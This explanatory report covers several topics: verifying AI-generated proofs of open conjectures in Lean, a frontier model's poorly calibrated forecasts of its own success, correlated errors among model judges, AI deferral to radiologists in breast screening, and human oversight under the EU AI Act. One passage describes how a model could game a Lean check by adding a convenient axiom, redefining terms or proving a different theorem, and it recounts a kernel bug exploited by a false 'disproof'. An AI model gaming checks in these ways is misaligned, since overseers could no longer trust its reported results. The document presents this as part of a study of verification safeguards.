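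## Open conjectures checked by a proof assistant

Lean, a proof assistant, can check every step of a mathematical proof written in its formal language, whereas deciding whether a court case supports a claim takes a trained reader. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI released results on ten open problems in August 2026, with Lean certificates for all ten. Researchers can also use such certificates to test a model's confidence on problems that have no answer key.

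In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. They asked it to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses calculus to study curved shapes. The model had to choose problems it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, and state a probability for each. It then worked on them for almost three weeks, with web search, computing tools and parallel copies of itself.

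An audit removed 13 problems. Eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, and five had faulty or unclear statements. The forecasts for the other 87 averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model solved nine (10.3%). The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that forecasting 50% every time would have scored.

The model often overestimated how close its progress had brought it to a solution. For example, it estimated an 85% chance of success on a conjecture about a surface called the critical hyperbolic catenoid. It reduced the question to the signs of two quantities but could not establish them.

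### Recalibrating the forecasts

| Stated chance | Problems | Average forecast | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

Histogram binning replaces each forecast with the success rate r of its band, which leaves only the r(1 − r) part of the Brier score:

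(42 × 0.048 × 0.952 + 19 × 0.053 × 0.947 + 17 × 0.176 × 0.824 + 8 × 0.375 × 0.625 + 0) / 87 ≈ 0.083

Most of the improvement comes from lowering every forecast. Giving all 87 problems the same 10.3% chance would score 9/87 × 78/87 ≈ 0.093.

Both figures are optimistic because the calculation fits and tests the correction on the same problems. A fairer test forecasts each problem from the success rate of the others in its band. The highest band has only one problem, so it is merged with the next one down, and the resulting score is 0.096. Ignoring the bands and forecasting each problem from the success rate of all the others gives 0.095, so nine successes are too few to show that the bands improve the forecasts.

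The evidence that the model can rank problems is also uncertain. The AUROC was 0.714, but some problems were closely related. One line of argument solved three of the nine, and another solved two. When Khaitan and colleagues allowed for this, using the 92 problems still open at the time of the forecasts, the 95% interval ran from 0.407 to 0.906, which includes 0.5, the value expected by chance.

If the ranking is real, it could help a mathematician choose what to try. The model solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, compared with five of the other 70. However, the study does not report the effort spent on each problem, and the model may have worked harder on the problems it rated highest. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested models on 492 conjectures about integer sequences and found that success rates rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold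 increase in spending, so a forecast of success means little without a stated budget.

Even perfectly calibrated forecasts of success could not tell a reader whether a finished proof is valid.

### What Lean adds

Someone first writes the theorem in Lean's formal language, usually with definitions from Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics. The model then writes a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. This check doesn't depend on the model's confidence. Of the nine solved problems, one had a forecast of 50% and two had forecasts of 85%, and all three proofs had to pass the same check.

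The people running the check still have to guard against cheating. A model could add a convenient axiom, change a definition to make the theorem trivial, or prove a different theorem under the same name. Adamczewski's system compares each submission with its own copy of the statement, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and runs the final check on a machine the model can't access.

The kernel can also have bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes one that let a maliciously written program pass off any false statement as a theorem. According to a postmortem quoted by the forum user skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar, who discovered the bug, had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that exploited it. The developers fixed the bug within an hour of the report. A separately written checker, nanoda,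 did not have this bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and a different one in nanoda.

Lean may reject a correct argument because the model failed to express it formally. A certificate may also depend on unproved assumptions. Mathlib lacks much of the theory behind geometric analysis, so Khaitan and colleagues added some geometric facts as explicit assumptions. They say in the abstract that this applies to "a couple of questions", but their descriptions of the proofs list such assumptions for eight of the nine solved problems. They call four other certificates essentially unconditional, but none of these is for a problem in the final count.

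### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind. Two of the model's answers were valid only because the study's versions of the problems left out a condition.

One conjecture was that, under certain conditions, any function f satisfying an equation with a parameter a must be quadratic whenever a is outside the range from −2/3 to −1/3. The equation requires a certain combination of the second derivatives of w = D^a to be zero, where D is a positive quantity computed from f. When a = 0, w equals 1 everywhere, so its derivatives are zero and the equation holds for any f. The model gave the counterexample f = (x² + y²)/2 + x⁴, which is not quadratic. Lean accepted the disproof, but the conjecture was not meant to include a = 0.

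The other conjecture was about generalized surfaces, in which each layer should count a whole number of times. The study's version left out that requirement, and the model built a counterexample from parallel planes with fractional weights, the largest about 0.018. Khaitan and colleagues excluded both problems. If they had relied on Lean alone, they would have counted 11 successes instead of nine.

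They also had one model translate each Lean statement back into literal English and another compare the result with the source. On an earlier draft, this test revealed a missing change of scale that would have made one theorem's conditions impossible to meet, and a missing part of another theorem's conclusion. After corrections, all 13 formalized problems passed, including the two with missing conditions. Presumably the researchers had left out those conditions when they wrote down the problems, before the translation into Lean.

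*Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) describes a more explicit version of the test. The judge checks whether the back-translation implies the original statement and whether the original implies the back-translation. If both hold, the match is exact. If only the first holds, the Lean statement is stronger than the original, and the test accepts it because proving a stronger statement also proves the weaker one. This reasoning fails for disproofs. Both faulty answers refuted a statement stronger than the intended one, which leaves the intended conjecture open.

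How often formal statements contain errors depends on the model that writes them. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on GPT-5.2 translate 227 textbook statements. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well formed, but only 57.7% also passed a check of their meaning by two model judges. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the translations the judges rejected were wrong.

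One statement was that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The textbook version is implicitly about invertible matrices, but Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore met every condition of the Lean version but did not contain the identity.

Newer models translate much better. When Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, a further review found translation errors in only four of 54 rejected statements and attributed most of the other rejections to the judge. Claude Opus 5.5 did part of that review, including on its own translations. Research problems may also be harder to translate than textbook ones.

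Translation into Lean is less reliable when the mathematics is wrong. *LeanSide* (2026) presents a system that checks students' proofs by translating them step by step. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In a common type of failure, the system corrected a student's mistake, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, because the Lean code would not compile with the mistake in it.

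The novelty of a result also needs a separate check. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that a model's apparent solution to a problem posed by Paul Erdős matched a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. In the 100-conjecture study, the model listed five problems as open although solutions had already appeared.

### Checks for answers that Lean cannot handle

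Most answers cannot be written as formal proofs, so they need weaker checks. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a guide to using AI agents in economic theory, recommends verification from "a source the prover cannot satisfy by agreement". Some checks meet that standard more closely than others.

Running a program comes close. While compiling its list, ChatGPT disproved a conjecture that a certain weighted surface area is below 2 for every convex body. Its counterexample was a nine-dimensional cube with sides of 4.8, whose weighted area is

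18 × e^(−1.44) × erf(1.2)⁸ ≈ 2.011

where erf is a standard function found in most mathematical software. Anyone can compute this without trusting the model. But if the conjecture had been true, no number of computed examples would have proved it. Software tests have the same limit: a program that gives wrong results for 1% of inputs still has a 37% chance of passing 100 random tests. If the model also writes the tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into both.

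Search-based fact-checking depends more on a model, because although the evidence comes from outside, a model chooses the search terms and interprets the pages. In SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024), a language model splits a finished long answer into single claims, searches the web for each and judges whether the results support it. *DeepFact* (2026) reports that its own checker sometimes missed crucial evidence, misread a nuance or overlooked a small claim inside a long sentence.

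The verdict also depends on which sources the checker uses. In a test on biographies, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that the subject's Wikipedia article supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search supported. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had people check 1,913 claims from chatbot answers against an average of nine web pages each, and the pages could not settle 29% of the claims. All six models they tested were less accurate on claims that directly answered the user's question than on supporting details, so overall accuracy overstates how accurately a checker judges the main answer.

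*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gave model judges a fact-checking tool for long factual answers. All of them agreed with the reference labels more often with the tool than without it, and those based on GPT-4-style models did better than human annotators.

### A second model with the same blind spots

A second model adds another judgment but no new evidence. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 888 written proofs that experts had already graded. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning effort accepted 79% of the valid proofs and rejected 73% of the invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs and rejected 38% of the invalid ones.

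A checker with those rates would be a poor substitute for Lean on open conjectures. Suppose a model submitted a proof for each of the 87 problems, and nine were valid. At GPT-5.5's rates, the checker would accept about seven valid proofs and 21 invalid ones, so three-quarters of the accepted proofs would be invalid.

Kong and colleagues deliberately chose proofs that were hard to judge. A stricter procedure can do better. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) had an agent check each step separately. The agent found the flaw in all 10 invalid proofs and passed 8 of 11 valid ones, though 21 proofs are too few to establish its error rates.

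Consulting more models helps less than it seems to, because they make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors.

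Suppose two models each get 300 of 1,000 four-choice questions wrong, and a user trusts an answer only when they agree. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the questions. If their errors have a correlation φ, both are wrong on a share of

0.3² + φ × 0.3 × 0.7

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured an average φ of 0.391 between nine model judges on a language task. The table is only an illustration because it combines that figure with the 60% from Kim and colleagues.

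| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 490 | 572 |
| Both wrong | 90 | 172 |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 30 | 103 |
| Share of agreed answers that are right | 94% | 85% |

Agreement between the two models still raises accuracy above the 70% of a single model. But with shared errors, the second model fails to expose 103 of the first one's 300 mistakes, compared with 30 if errors were independent. A user who assumed independence would be overconfident by nine percentage points.

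Kohli uses a standard formula to convert the correlation into a number of independent votes. For k judges, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With φ = 0.391, two judges count as 1.44 independent votes and nine count as 2.18. Adding more judges cannot raise the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the more than 99.9% expected if they had been independent.

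A majority vote of several models can be less accurate than the best model among them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best of the 15 was right on 90.5%.

### A model rereading its own work

Asking the same model to reconsider is the least independent check. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to school mathematics problems, and its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. Accuracy rose to 97.5% when the researchers used the correct answers, which a user would not have, to stop the model from changing anything it had already got right.

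Later results are more mixed. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in models' written reasoning and found that the models often corrected them as they continued. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. Some gains were large. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on mathematics rose from 17% to 43%.

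Much of this variation depends on how accurate the model was at the start:

change in accuracy = (1 − initial accuracy) × recovery rate − initial accuracy × harm rate

On the reading questions, Llama 3.1 70B corrected 35% of its wrong answers when it revised them (the recovery rate) and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones (the harm rate). But 89% of its answers were right before revision, so it had far more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct, and its accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points. At those rates, revision raises accuracy only for a model that starts below about 87%.

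A developer can try to predict which answers will benefit from revision. Revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on the reading questions from 81% to 72%, but revising only those chosen by a filter, which used signals from the first answer, raised it to 86%. On causal reasoning, a similar filter left Qwen3-Coder's accuracy at 56%, while revising every answer would have raised it to 84%.

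## Breast screening that sends uncertain scans to radiologists

A second model often makes the same mistakes as the first, but a trained person may catch them. Breast screening is well suited to sending uncertain scans to radiologists because radiologists are scarce and nearly all the mammograms (breast X-rays) they read are normal. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. Other countries generally use two, with a panel to settle disagreements, as *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* explains.

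In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) present CoDoC, software that decides for each scan whether to accept a screening model's reading or defer to radiologists. They tested it on past scans. MASAI, a randomized trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden, used an AI score to decide whether one or two radiologists would read each new scan.

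### When deferring is worthwhile

An owner should defer a case when

person's chance of being right − cost of asking > model's chance of being right

The cost is in the same units as the chances, so a cost of 3 points means that asking is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 3 percentage points. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes the optimal system in the same way.

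The rule fails when the model's confidence is higher than its accuracy. In the running example, the model is right on 80% of the 500 cases where its confidence is 95%, and on 60% of the 500 where its confidence is 85%. Suppose a radiologist would be right on 90% of the cases in each group.

| Cost of asking | Confidence used | Cases deferred | Right answers | Right answers minus cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
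| 3 points | Stated | 500 | 850 | 835 |
| 3 points | Recalibrated | 1,000 | 900 | 870 |
| 12 points | Stated | 0 | 700 | 700 |
| 12 points | Recalibrated | 500 | 850 | 790 |

With a 3-point penalty for sending a case to the radiologist, the model keeps the cases it is 95% confident about, although the radiologist would get 50 more of them right than the model. The owner therefore has to recalibrate the model before applying the rule. An underconfident model instead sends radiologists cases that it would have got right.

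The rule also requires an estimate of how likely the radiologist is to be right on each scan, which may be far from their average accuracy. If the radiologist struggles with the same scans as the model and gets only 55% of the second group right, sending them those scans lowers accuracy, however well calibrated the model is.

Overall accuracy is a poor target in screening because cancer is rare. In CoDoC's British test, 414 of 25,856 women had cancer, so clearing everyone would have been right 98.4% of the time. Researchers instead report sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whom the screening detects, and specificity, the share of women without cancer whom it clears.

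### How CoDoC learns when to defer

CoDoC learns from the model's score between 0 and 1 for each past case, the clinician's opinion, and whether the patient turned out to have the disease. It needs neither the images nor access to the model's workings (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*). This matters because regulators or makers often forbid hospitals from modifying a diagnostic model.

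Deferring changes the result only when the clinician disagrees with the model. At scores below the model's cutoff, the model clears the woman. Deferring then helps if the clinician recalls a woman who has cancer (calls her back for more tests), and does harm if the clinician recalls a healthy one. The advantage of deferring at such a score is

λ × (share of all women with cancer who have this score and whom clinicians recall) − (1 − λ) × (share of all healthy women who have this score and whom clinicians recall)

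where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much sensitivity counts relative to specificity. Above the cutoff, the model recalls the woman, so deferring helps when clinicians clear healthy women and does harm when they clear women with cancer. CoDoC defers at every score where the advantage is positive.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 past cases had cancer, and λ is 0.5. In a band of scores just below the cutoff, radiologists recalled 3 women with cancer and 10 healthy ones. The advantage of deferring is 0.5 × 3/100 − 0.5 × 10/9,900, or about 0.0145, so CoDoC defers. Among the lowest scores, radiologists recalled 1 woman with cancer and 250 healthy ones. The advantage is about −0.008, so CoDoC accepts the model's reading, even though that reading misses a cancer a radiologist would have caught.

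This procedure makes separate recalibration unnecessary, because CoDoC looks up how the model and the clinicians performed on past cases with a given score, such as 95%, instead of assuming the score is accurate. As with a calibration set, the past cases have to resemble the new ones.

An earlier design by Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, also handled confident readings automatically and referred the rest to radiologists. It searched for the score cutoffs that worked best on past cases. When the data include few cancers, many cutoffs do equally well, and there is no way to tell which will work on new patients. CoDoC smooths the score distributions before it computes the advantage, which gives a single answer. The two approaches performed almost identically with large datasets, but CoDoC did better on a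 New York dataset with only 26 cancers to learn from.

### Results on past scans

For the British test, Dvijotham and colleagues fitted CoDoC on 12,169 cases, 243 of them with cancer, and used about 48,600 more to choose its settings. A cancer counted as missed if doctors confirmed it within 39 months of a cleared scan. This rule partly explains the low sensitivities.

| Reading by | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per scan |
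|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| First radiologist alone | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
| Two radiologists, with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC, deferring to one radiologist | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |
| CoDoC, deferring to two, with arbitration | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

The last row shows the strongest result. CoDoC caught as many cancers as two radiologists, recalled fewer healthy women and needed a third as many readings. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false alarms, although the specificities in the table imply about 20%. If each deferred scan took the usual 2.1 readings, no radiologist would have looked at the scans of about two-thirds of the women.

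They also describe the version that defers to one radiologist as more accurate than double reading. That is generous, because this version caught about 13 fewer of the 414 cancers than double reading did. In their statistical tests, they count a loss of up to 5 percentage points in sensitivity as "non-inferior", but a screening programme might not accept a loss that large.

In New York, CoDoC used a different maker's model and raised specificity from the radiologists' 84.5% to 90.9%, with 53% fewer readings. Sensitivity stayed at 96.7%, but this was 29 of about 30 cancers, too few to rule out a real difference. The model from the British test did worse at another American centre, which had supplied none of its training data. Dvijotham and colleagues refitted CoDoC's deferral rule on local cases and left the model unchanged. CoDoC then caught 56.9% of cancers, compared with 50.0% for the radiologists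 and 48.3% for the model alone.

In the British test, the model recalled too many healthy women over 70. CoDoC deferred more of that age group's scans to radiologists, although it had no data on age, presumably because the model's scores for those scans tended to fall in the range where radiologists did better. This recovered much of the lost specificity, but the radiologists alone still did better for that group.

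Deferral does not help when the model's score does not indicate which cases the person would get right. Dvijotham and colleagues tried CoDoC with five commercial models that read chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, using data from nearly 24,000 people in Dhaka. It raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points for three of the models but did not improve the two best. To see whether a better rule could have helped, they let CoDoC use up to ten separate ranges of scores and fitted it directly on the test cases. Even with that advantage, it hardly improved on those two models. A model's owner can run the same check before paying for radiologists' time.

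All these results come from simulation, and Dvijotham and Cemgil call the research "purely theoretical". The radiologists had already read every scan without seeing the model's output, and CoDoC only chose whether to use the radiologist's recorded opinion or the model's output. A radiologist who receives only deferred scans would see more cancers and more difficult images than usual, and might read them differently.

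### A randomized trial in Sweden

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes MASAI, a trial of AI in routine breast screening. The trial randomly assigned each woman's scan to either the usual reading by two radiologists or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

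The score is a rank, because its makers set it so that each whole number covers about a tenth of all scans. It is not a probability, so it cannot be too high or too low in the way a probability can. Dividing up the reading requires only good discrimination, meaning that scans with cancer tend to score higher than scans without it. Studies of past scans had found 87% to 90% of screen-detected cancers in the top tenth.

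The table takes its results on cancers found and workload from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), its final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), and its counts of interval cancers from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last screening.

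| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In the AI group, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The trial's main measure was interval cancers, because screening missed them and they tend to be aggressive. The AI group had 12% fewer, but the 95% interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept any increase below 20%, so the trial shows that AI-supported reading is not much worse on this measure, but not that it is better.

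Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have been found at the next screening or later, or would never have caused symptoms. Finding them early may still help, since many were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. But 23 of the 76 were in situ cancers, which have not invaded the surrounding tissue, and Lång and colleagues mention overdiagnosis as a possible side effect.

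The rule for dividing up the reading probably explains few of the extra cancers found. One reader should find fewer cancers than two, and Lång and colleagues cite an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more per 1,000 women. The radiologists in the AI group also saw every scan's score, which may have swayed their judgement, and the software marked suspicious spots on scans with scores of 8 or more. They had instructions to recall the women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. The trial cannot separate the effects of these measures.

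MASAI therefore supports using a score to decide which scans get a second reading. It leaves open whether a model should clear women without a radiologist, which is CoDoC's bolder step. The trial also took place at only one reading centre, where 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. A less experienced group might do worse when reading alone.

The way a programme uses AI also affects how much work it saves. Roy, Sossavi and Molière conclude in their review, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, that triage consistently halves radiologists' workload without harming detection. Replacing the second reader with a model may save less, because disagreements between the model and the remaining reader go to arbitration. Many Swedish regions have begun introducing AI-supported screening, according to Lund University.

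### Training the model and the deferral rule together

CoDoC uses only the model's score to decide whether to send a scan to a radiologist, so it has to treat all scans with the same score alike. Suppose a model's confidence is 80% for each of two scans. Radiologists read 95% of scans like the first correctly, but only 70% of scans like the second. A confidence cutoff sends both scans to a radiologist or neither, while the best rule sends only the first.

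Learning to defer, as Mozannar and Sontag proposed it in 2020, trains the model and the deferral rule together on the cases themselves, so that it can find such differences. Its goal, as Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) explain in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, is to minimise the mistakes of the whole system, meaning the model's on the cases it keeps and the expert's on those it defers. The model's mistakes on deferred cases do not count, so in principle a small model can specialise in the cases it will keep.

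Training cannot minimise that count directly, because small changes to a network usually leave it unchanged. Mozannar and Sontag instead give the network an extra output for "defer" beside the usual one for each class. A softmax turns all the outputs into shares of 100%, and for each training case the loss is

−ln(share of the correct class) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × ln(share of "defer")

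The first term raises the share of the correct class, and the second raises the share of "defer" whenever the expert got the case right. After training, the system defers if "defer" has the largest share.

Minimizing this loss gives the right rule, because the system then defers exactly when the expert is more likely to be right than the model. For example, if the chance of cancer is 70% and the expert is right 90% of the time, the loss is lowest when the shares for cancer, no cancer and defer are in the proportions 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. Dividing by their sum, 1.9, gives shares of 37%, 16% and 47%, so the system defers. If the expert were right only 60% of the time, the shares would be 44%, 19% and 38%, and the system would predict cancer.

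Dividing these shares by the 53% that did not go to "defer" converts them to probabilities of disease. For cancer, this turns the 37% into the 70%, so anyone who reads the 37% as the chance of cancer will badly underestimate it.

Learning to defer requires an expert's opinion on many training cases, and possibly retraining when the experts change. It also requires access to the model, which a hospital with a locked commercial product does not have. Dvijotham and colleagues left the model unchanged for that reason, though they think training it together with the deferral rule might improve results further.

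### Deferring when several labels remain plausible

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. In *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) have the system accept the label when the set holds only one and defer to an expert when it holds more.

A model that classifies photographs of skin lesions might have a calibration set of 99 labelled photographs. For each one, the model's owner subtracts the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis from 1, so a higher score means a worse prediction. For 90% coverage, the owner sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest. If that score is 0.70, the prediction set for a new photograph includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives 92% to a mole, the set contains only that diagnosis. If it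 gives 55% to a mole, 35% to melanoma and 10% to other diagnoses, the set contains both mole and melanoma, and the photograph goes to a dermatologist.

The guarantee holds even for an overconfident model. If the model often gives the correct diagnosis a low probability, the 90th number is higher and the sets grow until they contain the correct diagnosis often enough. The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Random draws from the same group of patients meet this condition, but it may fail for patients from a hospital with a new camera or a different mix of diseases.

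The guarantee is also only an average over all cases, while the system acts alone on those with a single label. Suppose 600 of 1,000 photographs get one label and 400 get several. If the larger sets all contain the right diagnosis, overall coverage reaches 90% even if only 500 of the 600 single labels (83%) are right. An owner who wants 90% accuracy on the cases the system decides alone has to measure accuracy on those cases separately.

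Bary and colleagues also use the set to choose among several experts, picking the one with the best record on the labels in it. For example, one dermatologist might be right on 65% of all lesions but 85% of moles and melanomas, while a colleague is right on 80% of all lesions but only 60% of moles and melanomas. The photograph in the example would go to the first dermatologist.

In their experiments, this method used 840 labels per expert on skin lesions, while the versions of learning to defer it was tested against used 8,000. It was more accurate than all of them with two of the three models. However, the experts on skin lesions were simulated, with accuracies from 14% to 80%. The rule also doesn't compare the expert with the model, so it defers an ambiguous case even if every available expert is more likely than the model to be wrong. This could have happened with the two best tuberculosis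 models in Dhaka.

### Experts who are busy, tired or numerous

The cost of asking rises when cases are already waiting. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model that can pass questions to a small group of experts with a queue. The best policy defers an answer when its chance of being right is below

1 − (full cost of adding a case to the queue / cost of a wrong answer)

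The full cost of sending a case to an expert includes the delay to later cases. If a wrong answer costs $100 and sending a case costs $10 when the queue is empty, the system should defer answers that are less than 90% likely to be right. When a long queue raises the cost to $30, the threshold falls to 70%, so the system should no longer defer an answer that is 80% likely to be right.

Deferral can also hide overconfidence. The system learns whether an answer was right only if an expert reviews it, and the case may have to wait in a queue first. If the system accepts every answer with 95% confidence, it gets no feedback on them, even if a fifth are wrong. Saketos and colleagues therefore assume the lowest accuracy that the reviews so far make plausible. In a run of 50,000 questions, their formula treats a confidence level as 11% accurate if 8 of 10 reviewed answers were right, and as 73% accurate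 if 800 of 1,000 were right. The system therefore defers many cases at first and fewer as evidence accumulates. Their analysis assumes that experts are always right, but radiologists sometimes make mistakes.

An expert's skill can change within a day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity on mammograms was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. If specificity is all that matters, a model that correctly clears 78% of healthy women should defer to them in the early morning but not in the late morning. Mou and colleagues add a memory to learning to defer, so that the system considers whether the expert's recent decisions were right. Their version beat the ordinary one in tests on everyday images, chest X-rays and hate speech, all with simulated experts. Breast screening would be a harder setting, because it can take years to learn that a radiologist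 missed a cancer. A programme might have to mix in scans with known answers to notice in time that a radiologist is tired.

Adding experts can make the model worse. In the usual extension of learning to defer, each expert has a separate "defer" output, and the probabilities of these outputs and the classes must add up to 100%. With one expert who is right 90% of the time, a 70% to 30% choice between two classes becomes 37% to 16%. With ten such experts, it becomes 7% to 3%, and the network has trouble learning which class is more likely. Liu and colleagues showed this on ImageNet photographs by adding simulated experts on different dog breeds. The experts collectively knew more with each addition, but the accuracy of both the model and the whole system fell. Their remedy counts only one expert per training case, the one to whom the network currently gives the highest score among those who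 got the case right. The classes then share the total with at most one "defer" term, as they do with a single expert.

Experts can be miscalibrated too, and correcting their answers may make them worth asking. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather model that follows daily changes in temperature well but always forecasts too high. Its raw forecasts may not justify their fee, but they become useful once the system subtracts the usual error. The paper's method learns such corrections while it decides whom to ask, and on four test datasets it cost less than seven methods that use experts' answers unchanged. However, it needs the true outcome after every prediction, and a screening programme does not get that result for most of the women it clears.

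## The European requirement for human oversight, tested against experiments

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of every AI system it classes as high-risk, including software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. How much this oversight protects people depends on how well the human overseers notice a machine's mistakes, which many experiments have measured.

### What Article 14 requires

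The oversight rules are in Article 14 of the Act. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a company that develops a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
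- remain aware of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when their own evidence should make them doubt it
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- stop the system.

A stricter rule covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Another article requires organizations that use a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*.

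None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers the whole block of high-risk obligations, including Article 14. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside other products, and explains that lawmakers wanted technical standards and guidelines to be ready first.

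Article 14 does not specify how many errors an overseer must catch. Its premise is that someone who understands a system, sees its output and can override it will usually recognise a wrong output and act.

### Wrong advice about films

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how people respond when AI advice is wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In the first two experiments, people without AI declined 36% and 44% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6% and 3%.

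The other three experiments also paid some participants for accuracy.

| How people got the AI's answer | Paid for accuracy | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| On request | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| On request, with payment reminders | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| On request, with payment reminders | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
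| Automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

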